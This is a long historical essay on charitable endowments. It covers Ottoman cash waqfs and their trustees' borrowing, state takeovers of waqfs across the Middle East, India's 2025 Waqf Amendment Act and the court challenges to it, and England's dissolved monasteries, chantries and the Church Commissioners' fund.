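Founders usually wrote the lending rate into the deed. In 1513 one founder set aside 40,000 silver dirhems to lend at 10%, which would bring in 4,000 a year. From this he assigned daily wages of three dirhems to a schoolteacher, one to the teacher's assistant, one to a reciter of the Qur'an and two to the mutawalli, a total of about 2,500 dirhems a year. A founder who knew a school's costs could work out the rate needed to cover them. Kuran suggests that fixing the rate also made a fund of coins look more like a proper waqf, whose terms were not supposed to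 change.

The rule protected borrowers too. In Lefkoşa, Cyprus, a mutawalli lent to the poor at 20% or 30% although the deed allowed only 10%. The court noticed, and he faced a charge of fraud.

A mutawalli could profit from the same gap between waqf and market rates while obeying the deed, if he was the borrower. The gap was wide in the late seventeenth century. Bursa's cash waqfs charged between 10.6% and 10.8% from 1667 to 1693. French merchants in Istanbul, whose letters survive in Marseille, reported market rates of 20% in 1643, 25% in 1672 and 1686, and 18% to 20% over the following years. Cizakca writes that rates were high in Ankara too. The French letters also show that Istanbul's moneychangers, the sarrafs, borrowed at 12% to 13% and lent at about 20%.

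Suppose a mutawalli in the 1690s controls a waqf with 1,000 gruş. The sum is invented, but the rates come from the documents.

1. He lends the 1,000 gruş to himself at 10.6%, as the deed requires, and so owes the waqf 106 gruş at the end of the year.
2. He lends the money on, either to a sarraf or directly to merchants.
3. He collects the higher interest, pays the waqf its 106 gruş and keeps the difference.

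| He lends the money to | Interest he collects | He pays the waqf | He keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sarraf, at 12.5% | 125 | 106 | 19 |
| Merchants, at 20% | 200 | 106 | 94 |

The waqf gets 106 gruş either way, because its deed forbids it to charge more. If the founder had let the mutawalli lend at the market rate, most of the 94 gruş could have gone to the poor. She fixed the rate to restrain him, but this made a loan from her waqf worth much more than it cost, and he decided who got it.

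Part of the 20% compensated for the risk that some merchants would not repay. An ordinary borrower had pledged his house, so the waqf was fairly safe even if his ventures failed. Cizakca thinks mutawallis who borrowed from their own waqfs most probably pledged nothing. In that case the beneficiaries bore the risk of a 20% loan but received 10.6%.

None of this would have looked wrong in the yearly accounts, where a judge would have found 1,000 gruş lent at the right rate and 106 gruş received. After 1749, he could also have found the mutawalli's name in the list of borrowers if he had looked for it.

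### How much did they take?

Cizakca did the archival work, and his evidence for this story is thinner than Kuran suggests in summarizing it as established fact.

Two professional mutawallis in Bursa's Timurtaş district borrowed from the waqfs they ran. Halil Efendi ran seven waqfs in 1767 for a combined salary of about 76 gruş, and borrowed 14 gruş from two of them. His successor, Ahmet Efendi, ran six in 1785 for 50.5 gruş, and borrowed 79 gruş from four. Even with the widest margin in the table, Ahmet would have made only about 7 gruş a year from his loans, or a seventh of his salary.

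He probably did not have that margin. The Istanbul rate was 10% in 1748, according to the French letters, while Bursa's waqfs charged 11.5% the next year. If that one figure is typical, the gap had closed just as the clerks began to record who was borrowing. The arbitrage would have been profitable in the 1680s, but no lists of borrowers exist for that decade. Cizakca suggests that the mutawallis closed the gap by supplying more money to the market, but loans of 14 and 79 gruş were hardly large enough to do that. Bulut and Korkut view the system more favourably and credit cash waqfs with holding down usurious rates.

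Cizakca also estimates that about fifty people in Bursa borrowed from more than one waqf in 1767, and argues that most were probably mutawallis. The estimate comes from a sample in which only one man, Ali Molla, had borrowed from more than one.

Other evidence is better. In a larger sample of accounts from 1749 to 1823, Cizakca found mutawallis becoming steadily more important as borrowers. IslamicMarkets' *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs*, also from his book, mentions an Ottoman document which proves that sarrafs borrowed from cash waqfs. In 1863 the government told mutawallis to stop keeping interest that had no assigned purpose and send it to the treasury. This order suggests that many had been keeping such interest, which was simpler than arbitrage. Some mutawallis probably did borrow cheaply from their own waqfs and lend the money at a profit, but nobody knows how much the beneficiaries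 lost by it.

### Why only a fifth lasted a century

Kuran blames the fixed rates for the one-fifth figure. A founder chose a rate that suited the market of her day, and a century later her waqf could be earning half what other lenders earned. He attributes this explanation to Cizakca, who does think that fixed rates helped the sarrafs, and later the banks, overtake cash waqfs.

But a low rate does not by itself use up a waqf's capital. A waqf that lent at 11% and was repaid could pay for its feast every year and, by saving a little, still keep up with the coinage's loss of silver. The waqfs that vanished must have spent everything, lost money on bad loans or lost it to their mutawallis. Fixed rates may have contributed, especially if they led mutawallis to make risky loans, but the registers do not show why any particular waqf disappeared.

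Cizakca thinks a fifth is a respectable result. Nobody has calculated the equivalent figure for waqfs of land and buildings, which suffered from fires, earthquakes, worn-out soil and tenants who refused to pay more rent. Cizakca concedes in his book that these waqfs probably did better than cash waqfs. Some of the sultans' great foundations have lasted for centuries, but they are a poor guide to the average waqf.

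### Beyond Bursa

Recent studies of other Ottoman towns rely mostly on founding deeds, which do not record how long a waqf lasted and so cannot be used to check the one-fifth figure. The deeds do show that people went on founding cash waqfs in large numbers. *Long-Term Changes in the Creation of New Cash Waqfs in Istanbul* (Özvar and Yıldırım, 2022) counts almost 4,500 deeds from 1550 to 1900. Foundings there rose from about ten a year in the mid-eighteenth century to about thirty in the third quarter of the nineteenth, then fell sharply.

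The new funds were getting smaller, at least in the Balkans. Altay and Bulut (2024) studied 972 deeds from south-eastern Europe and found that the average founding corpus, adjusted for prices, fell from about 247,000 akçe in the sixteenth century to 37,000 in the eighteenth and 2,000 in the early twentieth. Part of the fall is due to a few very rich governors, who dominate the early deeds. Rates in the region ranged from 9% to 20%, so not every founder held the mutawalli to a rate near Bursa's 11%.

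In *Cash waqfs and commercial capital*, Stefini (2024) presents evidence that cash waqfs financed trade with Venice in the sixteenth century, challenging the view that they made only small loans to consumers. Bursa's silk merchants may have been unusual in borrowing so little, or lending may have changed by the time the town's clerks began to list borrowers.

Scholars also disagree about whether banks replaced the cash waqfs. Cizakca writes that banks superseded them, because by about 1908 all the cash waqfs together held some 91 million gruş, while the Ottoman Bank alone had lent 1,102 million. Altay and Bulut argue in their 2025 paper that banks did not replace cash waqfs in the nineteenth century, because people in small towns far from Istanbul still preferred a lender that asked for less paperwork. Both views can be right, since a few large bank loans can total more than many small waqf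 loans.

In 1954 the Turkish government pooled the money of the surviving Ottoman cash waqfs to create a bank. Cizakca criticizes fixed rates and the mutawallis who borrowed from their own waqfs, but he holds the state most responsible for the end of the cash waqf.

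## Waqfs under state management: from the Ottoman ministry to India's 2025 Act

The state's interest in cash waqfs was part of a much larger takeover. In 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II founded a Ministry of Imperial Waqfs, and over the next few decades it took charge of waqfs across the empire. The official reason was that mutawallis were untrustworthy. Koçi Bey, a palace adviser, had already called for the state to intervene in waqfs in 1630. He complained that people close to the sultan were turning state land into family waqfs, and urged the sultan to inspect every waqf founded in the previous 200 years and give the land of the unlawful ones to soldiers.

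### Where the money went

IslamicMarkets' *Waqf Centralization*, another extract from Cizakca's book, places the greatest blow to the waqfs in the 1830s. The government decreed that treasury officials, instead of the mutawallis, would collect what peasants on waqf land owed to the waqfs. By 1847 the rule covered every waqf in the empire. The treasury was to return a share of the money, but it decided how much. By 1845 it had stopped making regular payments, and twenty years later it was still paying late or in part.

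Under this rule, our invented farm would have kept its thousand acres, deed and three trustees, but the treasury would have collected the $500,000 a year and decided how much bread the poor received.

The new ministry was also expensive. It employed hundreds of officials whom no founder had provided for, while most waqfs went on paying their own mutawallis. It put waqf money into a factory that spun yarn for army uniforms and navy sails. The factory lost money because the state paid less than the market price. Later the ministry bought 468,220 liras' worth of shares in an Istanbul tramway company, while the public bought only 22,000. In 1941 the city took over the waqfs' shares for 200,000 liras, payable over fifteen years without interest. According to Kuran, waqfs also paid for imperial parades, new palaces and the repayment of foreign debt.

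Some of the diverted money went to useful purposes. In 1882 the government gave the Ministry of Education all the revenue of waqfs connected with education, and thirty years later this revenue still paid 80% of primary school teachers' salaries. A founder who had endowed a school might have accepted this use.

The ministry was no better at keeping accounts than the mutawallis it had replaced or supervised. Two successive ministers tried and failed to work out the waqfs' total revenue. The historian Nazif Öztürk identified 94 officials who were embezzling waqf funds in 1853. The Council of State reviewed the ministry's provincial work in 1868, condemned the results and recommended more centralization.

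Cizakca concludes that a dishonest mutawalli does little harm compared with a corrupt official who controls the whole system. He is sympathetic to waqfs, and since nobody knows how much the mutawallis had been taking, it is hard to say whether the poor lost on balance under central control. But central control did create a new danger, because a treasury that ran short of money could cut its payments to soup kitchens in several towns in the same year, while a mutawalli who robbed one kitchen did not affect the others.

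### Egypt, Algeria and the new municipalities

Egypt had tried central control long before, in the tenth century, when a caliph handed all waqf property to the public treasury, which sold the right to collect the revenue for 1.5 million dirhams. Income fell so far that even mosques went without proper maintenance, according to IslamicMarkets' *Centralization of the Waqf System*.

In 1812 Egypt's government nationalized the land of all existing waqfs but did not change the law on founding them, so rich Egyptians founded huge new ones. In the 1860s the government ordered all charitable waqfs to send their revenue to a common treasury, so that it could spend the money as it saw fit. Between 1952 and 2011, successive governments nationalized the non-religious waqfs and put the religious ones under close supervision. Egyptians now establish at most ten waqfs a year.

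After arriving in Algiers in 1830, the French army took over management of the city's waqfs, which then held about half the buildings there. France absorbed the public foundations into state property, including the one for the poor of Mecca and Medina. An 1844 ordinance protected Europeans who had bought waqf property by barring anyone from challenging the sales on the ground that Islamic law forbade them.

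Cities took over much of what was left. Residents of Istanbul and Tunis who knew London or Paris complained about their streets, sewers and fire protection. The municipalities founded from the 1850s on could raise taxes and set their own budgets, which no waqf could do. They could also take waqf land for roads if they paid compensation, and Kuran notes that this power let well-connected people obtain land for themselves.

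The Turkish Republic, founded in 1923, went further. According to Istanbul Tarihi's *The History of Waqfs and Their Administration*, waqf waterworks and cemeteries went to local authorities, schools to the Ministry of Education and forests to the state. Between 1947 and 1964 Turkey expropriated 153,588 dönüms of land (about 14,000 hectares) for farmers who had too little. Waqf land made up 53% of the total and all of the land taken in Istanbul.

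Poor terms seem to have discouraged founders. Only 56 new foundations appeared in Istanbul in the forty years after 1926. A 1967 law improved the terms, new tax exemptions followed, and people founded 1,646 between 1968 and 2012. Poverty after the war of independence may explain part of the earlier lull.

Where cities held elections, the people who used these services did gain some influence over them. They had no say over the mutawalli who managed a waqf fountain, but they could vote against the mayor if their taps ran dry.

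### Why sacred status stopped working

Mahmud II and his successors were less likely to look impious than earlier sultans because they presented themselves as better trustees. Their ministry promised to carry out founders' wishes more faithfully than corrupt mutawallis had.

Many people could believe this because waqfs already had a poor reputation. After centuries of family waqfs, dubious exchanges and leases that never ended, much waqf property looked more like a private fortune than a gift to God. Kuran thinks this made large-scale nationalization possible for the first time.

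The rich, including the high officials who had been the waqf's most powerful supporters, also needed the system less and had less reason to defend it. The Ottoman government formally gave up arbitrary confiscation of private property in 1838, and people could soon keep their wealth in bank accounts and company shares instead.

That left the clerics, many of whom lived on waqf stipends. Some reformers wanted to nationalize waqfs in order to weaken the clerics. According to Kuran, the government eased the effect on them by giving former mutawallis and judges jobs in the new agencies. Clerics had not always defended other people's endowments. In 1826 Mahmud II closed the lodges of the Bektashi dervish order and tried to confiscate their property, and Öyük notes in *Revisiting the 1826 Bektaşi Purge* that historians have depicted the clerics as indifferent.

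Foreign creditors also opposed the waqf system, since a lender could not seize waqf property for an unpaid debt. When the Ottomans asked for a loan in 1860, Britain's conditions included abolishing the system.

### Why the beneficiaries did not fight back

Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, argues that people had learned to be passive from the waqf itself, which may explain why the takeover met little resistance from below even though waqfs served a large part of the population. The founder wrote the deed without asking the beneficiaries what they wanted. They could not choose the mutawalli and had no right to see his accounts. They could complain to a judge, but they had to show that the mutawalli had broken the deed, and he held most of the evidence.

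Kuran examined 1,544 lawsuits about waqfs from seventeenth-century Istanbul. He writes in the main text that six accused a mutawalli of mismanagement or fraud and that beneficiaries brought none of them, but his footnote puts the number at 26, including one brought by a group of beneficiaries. By either count, such accusations made up less than 2% of the lawsuits. In the Anatolian town of Sivas, waqfs changed mutawalli 1,902 times between 1700 and 1850, and in 74% of cases the previous one had died in office.

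The mutawallis were the natural leaders of any resistance because they had money, staff and social standing. But waqfs generally could not pool their resources, and they could not spend money on politics. If thieves were robbing every school in a city, each mutawalli could ask the sultan for guards, but the schools could not form an association to ask together. Islamic law did not forbid the pupils' parents to organize, but they would have had no leaders, and each parent, like a small shareholder, had little reason to take on the effort and expense.

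European towns, universities and guilds were corporations, which could change their own rules and unite to oppose a royal tax. Kuran (2023), in *The Political Impotence of Islamic Waqfs*, adds that waqfs produced no political movement in more than a thousand years.

If beneficiaries were passive for a thousand years, their passivity cannot explain why confiscation mostly failed in the fifteenth century and succeeded in the nineteenth. The difference lay in the position of the officials and clerics who had previously protected waqfs. Kuran's argument better explains why nobody replaced them as protectors. Argun's dissertation on the years 1789 to 1839, *Elite configurations and clusters of power*, attributes the failure of reforms to conflict between rival elites, which also suggests that beneficiaries did not play a major part.

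Kuran allows that beneficiaries had some influence. He writes that rulers avoided popular waqfs because people who used a working school or fountain would have resented losing it. People could have this kind of influence without being organized. The shortage of lawsuits is also ambiguous, since people may have been satisfied or may have settled their complaints out of court, although Kuran cites evidence that they feared suing officials.

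Organization did not guarantee safety either. England's monasteries were corporations with members, land and lawyers, but Henry VIII still dissolved them. An association of soup kitchens probably could have done little about the French army in Algiers.

### India's waqf boards and the Sachar Committee

In India, beneficiaries can vote, form associations and go to court. The government supervises waqfs more than it acts as their trustee. Most waqfs still have a mutawalli, but under the Waqf Act of 1995 each state government sets up a board with general oversight of the waqfs in its state. The boards are entitled to 7% of the waqfs' income.

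In March 2005 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh appointed a committee under a retired judge, Rajinder Sachar, to study the condition of India's Muslims. The committee reported in November 2006 that India had about 490,000 registered waqf properties. According to the report's figures, as reproduced by Sabrang, the properties covered about 600,000 acres and had a book value of 60 billion rupees, but earned only 1.63 billion rupees a year, or 2.7% of that value.

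Even that low return was overstated, because the book values were badly out of date. By one estimate, the waqf property in Delhi alone was worth more than 60 billion rupees. The committee thought the properties could earn at least 10% if used efficiently, and Nadvi quotes it as putting that return at about 120 billion rupees a year. This implies a market value of 1,200 billion rupees, twenty times the book value, and an actual return of about 0.14%.

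The 10% target was probably too high. The Oxford and Cambridge colleges described earlier earned less than half that, and they did not have to earn income from mosques and graveyards. But even the 2.3% that the colleges earned on housing would have brought in about 28 billion rupees, seventeen times what the waqfs received. Unless the valuation was far too high, India's poor Muslims were losing most of what these endowments could have given them.

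The committee gave several reasons. Many tenants paid rents fixed decades earlier, other people occupied waqf land without paying at all, and the boards lacked the powers and staff to stop them. An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald cites the committee's finding that one board's chief executive had a background in traditional medicine and another had failed his tenth-grade exams. TwoCircles' *Suggestions for Waqf* reports the committee's conclusion that state governments commonly encroached on waqf land. A board that tried to recover such land had to act against the government that had set it up.

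Income has risen since then, though from a very low base. According to figures in the Parliament Digital Library, the boards collected 362 million rupees from their 7% levy in 2017–18. This implies a waqf income of about 5.2 billion rupees, still only 4% of the committee's target. The estimate excludes any waqfs that did not pay the levy.

### The Waqf (Amendment) Act 2025

India's parliament passed a major revision of the 1995 waqf law in April 2025, by 288 votes to 232 in the lower house and 128 to 95 in the upper. The revision renamed the law the Unified Waqf Management, Empowerment, Efficiency and Development Act, or UMEED, which means "hope". Opponents immediately challenged it in the Supreme Court. On 15 September 2025 the court refused to suspend the whole Act but blocked or limited parts of it until it could hear the case in full.

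| Subject | What the Act changed | The court's interim order |
|---|---|---|
| Who can found a waqf | Only someone who has practised Islam for at least five years | Suspended the five-year rule |
| "Waqf by user", which treats land as waqf because of long religious or charitable use | Ended it for new claims | Left the change in force |
| Deciding what is waqf property | Removed the boards' power to decide; gave a state official the power to inquire into land claimed by the government | Allowed inquiries, but let waqfs keep the land until a tribunal rules on ownership |
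| Non-Muslim members | Required them on the boards and the Central Waqf Council | Allowed at most three on a board and four on the council |
| Registration | Required waqfs to enter their property on a central online portal | Left the requirement in force |

The government says the Act is meant to address secrecy and mismanagement. It provides for audits and a public register, which would let people find out what a waqf owns. Ottoman beneficiaries usually could not do this. Under the old law, a board could itself decide that land was waqf property, even though it had an interest in the outcome. The government argues that non-Muslims can sit on the boards because the boards regulate property and do not perform religious duties.

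Critics reply that the new arrangement has the same fault in reverse, because when the government claims waqf land, the official who investigates works for the government. APCR, a civil rights group, argues in its petition that the Act violates constitutional rights to equality, religious freedom and property. It says the 1995 law was adequate and that advisers could have dealt with inefficient boards and mutawallis.

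The loss of "waqf by user" matters most for old mosques and graveyards that have no deed. Shrivastava notes in *UMEED portal and the crisis of trust* that the government's portal held only 1,083 deeds for 872,000 properties. The Act lets registered waqfs by user keep their status unless the land is in dispute or belongs to the government. This exception could be large, because the government can create a dispute by claiming the land.

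Both sides have a point about the records. A study by LBSNAA, the academy that trains India's senior civil servants, found poorly kept waqf records that sometimes contradicted the official surveys. A complete register would help an honest supervisor, but a dishonest one could use it to find properties that lack papers. On the other problems, the Act is a poor match for the Sachar Committee's diagnosis. The committee blamed the state for taking land and wanted stronger boards, but the Act weakens the boards and gives state officials a larger role. There is little evidence yet of how officials would use that role, because the court's order has limited their powers.

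### Where matters stand in late 2026

Waqfs had six months to register their property on the portal, but only 27% of the properties were registered by the December 2025 deadline. Shrivastava blames distrust of the government, though missing documents would have the same effect. Some boards got more time. In August 2026 Kerala's board still had nearly 25,000 of its 60,000 properties to upload by 7 September, and asked for four more months, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks Centre reply on Kerala Waqf Board plea to extend UMEED* (2026).

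The boards themselves remain weak. Delhi's had no head in October 2026, three years after its elected members' term had ended.

The opposition, however, is far better organized than any Kuran found among Ottoman beneficiaries. The Supreme Court initially chose five lead petitions and reduced another 135 to applications within those cases. On 3 November 2026 it let the other applicants file full petitions, Bakshi (2026) reports in *Waqf Amendment Act 2025*. The government's lawyer had objected that the number of cases would become unmanageable. Both sides must finish their written pleadings by 31 December, and the next hearing is on 21 January 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *SC to hear pleas challenging Waqf (Amendment) Act's validity* (2026).

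## Church endowments in England: monasteries, chantries and the Church Commissioners

A medieval English landowner who feared for his soul could found a chantry. He gave land to support a priest, who said mass every day at a particular altar for the founder and his family, and these masses were meant to continue forever. Catholics believed that most souls suffered in purgatory before they reached heaven, and that masses shortened their time there. The founders who paid for prayers through Istanbul's waqfs had similar hopes.

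A chantry priest in the fifteenth century might earn £6 a year. Land usually cost about twenty times its annual income, so the chantry's founder needed land worth about £120. English kings lost money when land was given to the Church, because an ordinary landowner's heir owed payments to the lord above him when the landowner died, but a monastery never died. Statutes of 1279 and 1290 therefore banned such gifts, and founders usually had to buy a royal licence exempting them.

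Before the ban, patrons had given mostly to monasteries. They founded about 600 in the century after the Norman Conquest of 1066, according to *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015). New monasteries became rare after 1300, and chantries took their place as the popular way to show piety.

### How a dead founder policed his priest

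The main beneficiary of a chantry was its dead founder, who could not complain if the priest missed a mass or a trustee kept the rent.

Many founders appointed overseers in their deeds. They might ask the mayor or the churchwardens to inspect the accounts every year, and set aside a few shillings to pay them for attending the anniversary service. They might also have the priest's wages docked for masses he missed.

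Other founders added a default clause, under which the land passed to another church or back to the founder's heirs if the masses stopped for a stated period. Rather like the threat of a company takeover, this gave a living outsider a financial reason to watch the trustees. The farm in the invented example has no such outsider. The clause had weaknesses, though. The other church gained only if the masses stopped, so it had no reason to help a struggling chantry, and an heir could use a brief lapse as an excuse to take the land.

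Henry VII combined several of these methods. His 1504 agreement with Westminster Abbey set financial penalties if the monks neglected his masses, and he involved other churches and public bodies in the arrangements.

Such checks could work because people could see whether a priest said his daily mass, though not whether it helped the founder. Parishioners came to the extra services, and some chantry priests also taught children or sang in the choir, so people noticed when a priest was missing.

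The checks also relied on the overseers remaining willing. York had agreed to pay for a number of chantries, but the cost became a burden as the city's economy declined. In 1536 it obtained an Act of Parliament releasing it from paying for several of them.

### Who lived off the monasteries

Monasteries had a wider purpose than chantries. Their monks prayed for the patron's family, took in travellers and gave alms. Patrons were entitled to stay at the monastery. A family could sell its rights as patron, and these rights passed to the Crown if the family died out.

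Some of the income went to people the founders had not meant to support. Monasteries paid noblemen as stewards, often more for their protection at court than for any work. They also sold corrodies, which entitled the buyer to food and lodging for life. Like the double-rent lease on waqf property, a corrody brought in cash for the current abbot and left his successors with the cost. Kings also sent retired servants to live at monasteries for free.

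An absentee abbot could take much more. In France and Scotland, kings often gave abbeys to courtiers or relatives who drew the income and lived elsewhere. This was rare in England, but Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, held the rich abbey of St Albans from 1521 while also archbishop of York.

The poor seem to have received little from the monasteries. The historian Alexander Savine studied a royal survey of church income made in 1535 and found that monasteries spent less than 3% of their income on alms. His figure is probably too low, because the survey mainly counted alms that a founder had made compulsory, and later estimates are higher. Even if the true share was twice as large, the poor would have received less than 6% of monastic income.

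### The dissolutions

England and Wales had 825 monasteries in 1535. Savine estimated their net income at roughly £136,000 a year, probably more than the king's own ordinary revenue. By 1540 no monasteries were left, and the chantries were gone within another decade. The traditional count of chantries and free chapels, from the Elizabethan antiquary William Camden, is 2,374.

| Measure | What the Crown took | Official reason |
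|---|---|---|
| Act of 1536 | Monasteries with an income below £200 a year | Monks in small houses were living sinfully |
| Surrenders of 1537–1540, confirmed by an Act of 1539 | The larger monasteries | The monks had given them up voluntarily |
| Chantries Act of 1545 | Power to take chantries during Henry VIII's lifetime | Private people were seizing them, and the king had wars to pay for |
| Chantries Act of 1547 | Almost all remaining chantries | Purgatory was a false belief, and the money could support schools and the poor |

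Heldring and colleagues report that Henry first meant to keep the monastic land and live off its income. He set up a ministry to manage it, but soon began selling the land to finance a war with France. Most manors went for a fixed price of twenty years' income. At that price, the invented farm, which earns $500,000 a year, would have sold for its full $10 million, so buyers did not necessarily get a bargain. But the Crown gave up a permanent income to pay for a few campaigns.

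Many of the buyers were the monasteries' own former officials, including the bailiffs who had collected the rents and the stewards who had represented the monks to the outside world. They were best placed to defend the endowments, and the sale gave them a reason not to. Most of the monks and nuns received pensions, but the dead patrons got nothing.

There was also no fund to replace the alms. In *As ‘cold as charity’?*, an article on English charity law, Dunn (2000) regards Henry's actions as an important step in moving responsibility for the poor from the Church to the state. The compulsory poor rates that eventually did this came decades later.

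### Money and doctrine

Henry VIII closed the monasteries while he still believed in masses for the dead, so the Protestant Reformation does not fully explain the closures. The Act of 1536 even contained praise for the larger monasteries, which he closed within four years. His will, made in December 1546, left land to pay priests at Windsor to pray for his soul for as long as the world lasted.

Confiscation also had Catholic precedents. English kings had taken over priories that depended on monasteries in France, and in the 1520s Wolsey closed some twenty monasteries to pay for a college at Oxford and a school in Ipswich. Henry's government had also been limiting new endowments for financial reasons. Dunn cites a statute from the early 1530s that cancelled certain gifts lasting more than twenty years, because they escaped feudal dues.

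Doctrine mattered more in 1547, when Protestants controlled the government of Henry's young son, Edward VI. The new Act condemned "vain opinions of purgatory". If purgatory did not exist, the masses did nothing for the founder, and he lost nothing when they stopped. Edward's ministers could therefore argue that a chantry had no valid purpose to carry out, whereas a sultan who seized a waqf had to claim that he would carry out its purpose better than the mutawalli.

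Edward VI's government also needed money, for a war in Scotland, and sold much of the chantry land quickly. Some went to schools, but far less than the Act had led people to expect. The need for money is enough to explain why the monasteries were dissolved, but dissolving the chantries probably took a religious motive as well. Henry VIII's earlier Act against them was based on money alone, and it lapsed when he died, before he had taken many.

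Mary I, who became queen in 1553, restored Catholic worship and made masses for the dead lawful again. But she could not force the return of monastic land because so many powerful families now owned it, and in 1554 the Pope's representative agreed to let them keep it.

### Did breaking up the endowments make England richer?

England is a better place than the Middle East to test Kuran's claim that tying up land holds back an economy, because Henry VIII broke up the endowments in some parishes and not in others.

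Heldring and colleagues digitised the 1535 survey, which lists every manor that each monastery owned. They identified which of about 15,000 parishes had contained monastic property, and compared those parishes with the rest before and after the sales.

Monks do not seem to have started with better land. Patrons gave monasteries land from their own estates, which William the Conqueror had deliberately scattered so that no lord could raise a large army in one place. Manors that passed to monasteries between 1066 and 1086 had been neither much richer nor much poorer than others beforehand. Tax records also show that the two groups of parishes developed in parallel until the 1530s.

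Afterwards they diverged:

| Outcome | Parishes with former monastic land, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Presence of gentry (landowners below the nobility), 1700 | 35% more likely |
| Catholics, 1767 | 33% fewer |
| Employment in agriculture, 1831 | 15% lower |
| Employment in trade and handicrafts, 1831 | 13% higher |
| Presence of a textile mill, 1838 | One percentage point more likely, where the average was 4% |

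Former monastic parishes also registered more agricultural patents and had higher wheat yields.

The proposed explanation depends on leases as much as on sales. After the Black Death killed a large part of the population in the fourteenth century, tenants were scarce and could bargain for a "copyhold of inheritance", which fixed their rent forever. Landlords who agreed to this had no reason to improve the land, since any gain would go to the tenant. Monasteries resisted these demands more successfully than other landlords. In a sample of 2,136 monastic tenancies, 13% were copyholds of inheritance, compared with about a third of all land in England. When the Crown sold monastic land, the buyers could therefore raise rents, change tenants and invest.

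Monks could not sell their land, which kept it from people who might have used it better. But they were tougher on their tenants than lay landlords were, and much tougher than the mutawallis whose tenants eventually claimed to own waqf buildings. The buyers of monastic land profited from both the freedom to sell it and the monks' good management.

The study is strong evidence that the sales changed the parishes where they happened, but weaker evidence of their effect on England as a whole, because a mill in one parish may have drawn workers and capital from a neighbouring one. The authors say their sample of tenancies may not be representative. They also write in places that monasteries owned a third of all land, but their fuller account gives that share to monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together, so the sales freed less than a third.

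The gains also went to different people from those who bore the losses. Paupers who lost their bread in 1539 did not benefit from textile mills three hundred years later. The gentry did gain, and their share of English land rose from about 25% in 1436 to between 45% and 50% in 1688.

### Which endowments survived

Henry had made himself head of the English Church in 1534, and he still needed bishops and parish priests to run it. Bishoprics and parishes kept most of their endowments, although the Crown forced bishops into very unequal exchanges of land. Henry also turned several monasteries into cathedrals.

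The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge were also in danger, because they owned land and prayed for their founders, and the 1545 Act covered them. Henry had the Cambridge colleges surveyed, found that they supported many scholars on modest incomes, and left them alone. The next year he founded Trinity College there with former monastic property. The 1547 Act exempted both universities, along with the schools at Eton and Winchester. Unlike a chantry priest who only said masses, a college could drop its prayers for the dead and go on teaching, and it trained the clergy and officials whom the government needed. Many former students of the colleges already worked at court.

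Other endowments survived because someone paid for them. London's livery companies, the city's trade guilds, had managed many chantries, and in 1550 they bought back the confiscated rents for nearly £19,000. Many chantry schools also stayed open, but the Crown now paid the schoolmaster a fixed salary instead of the income from the land. This salary often stayed the same while prices rose steeply during the rest of the century.

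### From many endowments to one fund

Until 1534, English clergy paid taxes to the Pope. Henry VIII took these over, and in 1704 Queen Anne gave the revenue to Queen Anne's Bounty, a new fund to help poor clergy. From 1836 another body, the Ecclesiastical Commissioners, took surplus income and later estates from bishops and cathedrals and used them to pay for clergy in poorer parishes. The two bodies merged in 1948 to form the Church Commissioners, according to the Church of England's *The Church Commissioners*.

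Pooling let the Church move income from old endowments to places that now needed it, which Ottoman mutawallis could not do. A medieval gift to the bishop of Durham could now pay a curate in a Lancashire mill town that the giver had never heard of. Pooling also meant that one set of trustees could lose money for every beneficiary at the same time.

In the late 1980s the Church Commissioners were paying for clergy salaries and for pensions, whose cost was rising fast, and they could generally spend the fund's income but not its capital. This encouraged them to choose investments that paid a high immediate income. They also borrowed heavily to develop property, including shopping centres and offices in Britain and America. When the property market fell, the fund lost about £800 million between 1989 and 1992, more than a quarter of its value. Any large owner of property would have lost some money,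 but the borrowing made the Commissioners' losses worse.

The Commissioners already answered to Parliament and to the General Synod, the Church's own assembly, but most people learned of the losses only from an article in the *Financial Times* in July 1992. The losses involved no theft, but they still hurt parishes, because the Commissioners cut their support for clergy pay and congregations had to give more.

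The Church then moved much of the fund's future pension cost to parishes and dioceses (the districts under each bishop), which pay for the pensions clergy have earned from 1998 onward. The Commissioners still pay for those earned earlier. The National Institutions Measure 1998 reorganised the Church's central bodies and cut the number of Commissioners from 95 to 33. Outside actuaries now advise on how much the fund can afford to spend.

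An order of 2012 later changed the rule that had favoured high-income investments. According to the Church Commissioners' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the trustees can now spend part of the fund's total return, whether it comes from rent and dividends or from rising prices. They no longer need to choose a shopping centre over a growing company because it pays more income this year. They also have a temporary power, which expires in 2032, to spend capital on the old pensions.

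The Church Commissioners' endowment fund was worth £11.6 billion at the end of 2025 and had returned an average of 9.2% a year over thirty years. Civil Society's *Church of England's endowment fund grows to £11.6bn* (2026) ranks it as the second-largest charitable fund in England and Wales. The fund covers about a fifth of the Church's running costs.

The fund's success has brought pressure to spend. The Commissioners have agreed to distribute £1.6 billion over the three years from 2026, and have since brought some of it forward to 2025 for survivors of abuse in the Church. That is about 4.6% of the fund each year. Their target return is 4% above inflation, so if they only hit the target, the fund will slowly shrink in real terms. Their actuaries have told them they cannot sustain this spending in the medium to long term. The archbishops say so in the report's foreword, which is a plainer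 warning than most trustees in this history gave their beneficiaries.

### The £100 million for links with slavery

In January 2023 the Commissioners published research into the origins of their money. It found that Queen Anne's Bounty had invested in the South Sea Company between 1714 and 1739, when the company trafficked about 34,000 enslaved Africans, and had accepted gifts from people enriched by slavery. In response, the Commissioners committed £100 million over nine years to a plan known as Project Spire. They plan to put the money in a new permanent fund whose returns will eventually pay for grants, particularly to communities still affected by slavery.

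The money would come out of the existing endowment, as the Diocese of Bath and Wells' *Healing, support and justice* (2024) confirms. Critics say the trustees have no right to use it this way. The London think tank Policy Exchange, in *The Case Against Reparations* (2025), calls the plan a diversion of funds intended for parishes. Conservative MPs and peers made the same argument in a letter to Sarah Mullally, now Archbishop of Canterbury, in December 2025.

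Some critics also dispute the history, arguing that the Bounty mostly held South Sea annuities, which were closer to government debt than to a share in the company's slave trading. The Commissioners stand by their findings, which they say forensic accountants produced and academic historians reviewed.

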